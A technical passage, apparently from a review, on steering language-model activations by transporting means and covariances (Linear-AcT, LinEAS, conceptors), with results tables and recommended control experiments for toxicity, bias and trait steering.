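Knott and Smith derived the map for normal distributions in 1984. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to language models in *Representation Surgery* (2024). They proved that a translation is the smallest affine edit, in average squared distance, that makes the means equal, which justifies ordinary steering by the mean difference. They also proved that T gives the smallest affine edit that makes both the means and the covariance matrices equal, provided both matrices have full rank and the analyst knows which activations belong to which condition. Neither result assumes normal distributions. If the covariance matrices are already equal, the two edits are the same.

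They first studied gender bias in predicting a person's profession from a short biography. They moved the activations of men's biographies to match those of women's, and then trained a linear classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises a profession correctly, combined over professions as a root mean square. In another experiment, they edited the last hidden activation of GPT-2 Large at each step of text generation if it was closer to the mean for toxic text than to the mean for other text.

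| Measure | No edit | Mean | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxic completions, GPT-2 Large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Perplexity of the completions | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariance reduced the gender gap clearly more than the translation did, and the classifier's accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points compared with no edit. But the classifier was trained on the edited activations, so this result shows what those activations contain, not how a language model behaves. In a similar experiment on tweets in two American dialects, matching the covariance gave no further improvement.

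The toxicity experiment tests behaviour, but the gain from matching the covariance is harder to interpret there. The translation lowered toxicity by 9 points and raised perplexity by 3.3. Matching the covariance lowered toxicity by another 7 points and raised perplexity by another 2.7. The ratio is almost the same, so a longer translation might have done equally well. Singh and colleagues also fitted the maps on the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step, and they suggest that this mismatch is one reason several existing methods did better.

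### Coordinate-wise and cluster-wise transport

A full covariance matrix is expensive to estimate, and later methods avoid it in different ways. Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treats every coordinate separately. It sorts the coordinate's values in A and in B, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line. For normal distributions the line is

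$$x_j \;\mapsto\; \mu_{B,j}+\frac{\sigma_{B,j}}{\sigma_{A,j}}\,(x_j-\mu_{A,j}),$$

where σ is the coordinate's standard deviation. The method thus matches means and variances and ignores correlations. If only the correlations of a normally distributed cloud change, the map leaves every activation where it was. Linear-AcT fits the layers one after another, so the map for each layer takes account of the edits below it.

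The same paper tests an otherwise identical version that shifts only the mean, which makes the comparison in the table cleaner than most. The truthfulness score is accuracy on TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text with the edits meant to reduce toxicity applied.

| Model and measure | No edit | Means | Means and variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic completions | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
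| Gemma 2 2B, perplexity | 13.98 | 14.21 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, toxic completions | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, perplexity | 9.06 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Matching the variances had no effect on toxicity and made Gemma slightly less fluent. It improved truthfulness by 0.9 points in Gemma, which is more than the variation between runs, and by 0.3 points in Llama, which is within that variation. It also made the strength of the edit easier to set. When the task was to make Gemma write about a given concept, such as football, Linear-AcT worked best at full strength, as the theory predicts, while the pure shift worked best at about 2.5 times its nominal strength.

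*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *LinEAS*, keeps the separate line for each coordinate but trains the maps for all layers together. The training loss sums the distances between the sorted values of A and B over every coordinate and layer. It has no term for correlations, but the variances at one layer depend on correlations at the layers below, so some of that information can enter the maps indirectly.

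With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic answers on a difficult set of prompts from 13.4% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 2B, while Linear-AcT reduced them to 7.8%. LinEAS was slightly better than Linear-AcT in two Qwen models and slightly worse in DeepSeek 7B. Both methods match the same properties, so the improvement must come from the joint training or the different choice of layers.

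Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, divide the activations from each condition into clusters and move activations from the clusters of A towards those of B. Each activation moves by a weighted average of the differences between cluster centres, with more weight on nearby clusters. In terms of the law of total covariance, the method accounts for the spread of the cluster means but not the spread within clusters. The underlying theory includes a matrix like T for each pair of clusters, but the method omits it because covariance estimates for single clusters are too noisy. Averaging can also cancel a change if a cluster in A corresponds equally to clusters in B on opposite sides of it. In models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the method generally changed behaviour more than a single translation did. This supports allowing for clusters,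 but does not test the effect of changing the spread within them.

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) adjusts covariance as well as the mean, but only within one attention head at a time. It chooses a target mean and covariance that a classifier would accept as desirable with high probability, so the target covariance may not match that of any observed condition. This makes the method less suitable than T for testing whether an observed change affects behaviour.

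The evidence that covariance affects behaviour is therefore weak. Of these experiments, the one on toxicity in GPT-2 comes closest to testing the full covariance matrix, but it did not include a translation of equal size for comparison.

### Controls

The simplest control to add is a translation along δ that moves activations as far on average as the full map does. If the translation changes behaviour as much as the full map, the covariance has contributed nothing specific to the effect.

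To test whether the directions of the covariance change matter, the analyst can keep the eigenvalues of T − I and assign them to random directions within the same principal components. The resulting map will usually move the activations by a different distance. With baseline variances of 100 and 1, for example, doubling all deviations along the first axis moves a typical activation by 10, and doing so along the second moves it by 1. The random map therefore needs rescaling until the average squared movement

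$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(T-I)\,\Sigma_A\,(T-I)\big]$$

equals that of the real one, with all eigenvalues of T still positive.

One random map is not enough as a control. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a vision-language model, uses 20 draws for each type of control and scales random directions to the same norm as the real one. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If the random edits also change behaviour substantially, the model may be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. *Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects such cases even when the targeted edit has a much larger effect.

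Shuffling the labels as in the permutation test, then fitting and applying T, tests the fitting procedure. With ample data the resulting map is close to the identity. With too little data it can be far from it, and any effect on behaviour is then an effect of estimation noise. (A fitted rotation needs scrambled pairs instead, as in the tests of RoSh.)

The prompts used to measure behaviour should be separate from those used to estimate the means and covariances and to choose the layer and strength. Running every edit on the same held-out prompts with the same random seeds makes the comparison more precise.

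Measuring fluency can reverse the conclusion drawn from an intervention. In the LinEAS experiments, adding the mean difference at every layer of DeepSeek 7B cut toxic answers on the difficult prompts from 18.6% to 0.3%. But perplexity rose above 1,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 48% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

### Conceptors without their fitted matrix

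Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, give the clearest warning against crediting a covariance matrix with the effect of a whole edit. A conceptor is a soft filter fitted to the covariance matrix R of activations recorded while a model shows some trait:

$$C = R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

Its eigenvalues are close to 1 in directions where these activations vary a lot and close to 0 elsewhere. The parameter α sets where the transition lies. Using I − C should therefore suppress the directions associated with the trait. In practice, the edit also contains a centre m, the mean of the activations that show the trait, and a gain β:

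$$F(x) = m+\beta\,(I-C)(x-m).$$

Along a direction with variance λ, the edit multiplies deviations from m by β/(1 + α²λ). At the setting taken from earlier work, α = 0.05 and β = 2, a variance of 40 gives a factor of 1.82, and only directions with a variance above 400 would shrink. The smallest factor across three models and seven traits was 1.66, so all 21 fitted maps expanded every direction, although the matrix was meant to suppress some of them.

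The control removes the matrix and keeps everything else:

$$F_0(x) = m+\beta\,(x-m).$$

Razdan and Balamurugan compared the two edits on four traits (sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy) in three models, with 20 questions and two samples per question. This gave 480 pairs of responses with matched random seeds. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The average difference between the edits ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 points over the 12 combinations of model and trait, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero.

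The texts of 285 pairs still differed. That alone is not evidence of a behavioural effect, because a tiny change in the model's next-word scores can alter one sampled word and therefore all the text after it. The automated judges' scores were also not very reliable. On a subset of five questions about sycophancy, one judge's scores gave an effect of +18 points for the matrix in the smallest model, and another's gave −10. The result also doesn't prove that the edits are equivalent, because some intervals are wide, such as the one for sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B, which runs from −13 to +2.

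With β = 2, the control doubles every deviation from m, which quadruples every variance. It also moves the mean of ordinary activations, μ, by μ − m, which is the same as steering away from the trait by the mean difference. The experiment therefore tests only what the shape of the fitted matrix adds to a translation and a uniform expansion.

On held-out activations, the part of the edit due to the matrix was small, between 0.1% and 7.8% as large as the displacement produced by the control. With α = 0.2 it would be up to 55% as large, and with α = 2 up to 130%, but no matched responses were generated at those settings. An analyst should compute this ratio before running a behavioural test, because a null result means little if the component barely changes the activations.

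The conceptor also describes how activations vary while the model shows the trait, but not how that variation differs from the baseline. The covariance of the paired differences is more relevant to a change between conditions. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted conceptors to these differences too, at later layers, and found a higher effective rank than for the activations themselves in all 21 comparisons, possibly because subtraction cancels what both members of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, which removes some of the dominant directions.

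They did not steer with these conceptors, so the higher rank only describes the activations, though it suggests that an edit limited to a few directions could miss much of the variation between pairs. In a separate test, they searched for the direction in which activations showing a trait varied most relative to those for other traits, and added it as a steering vector. This vector did better than the mean difference in only 1 of 14 settings. But adding a constant vector moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about how changing the variance along that direction would affect behaviour.
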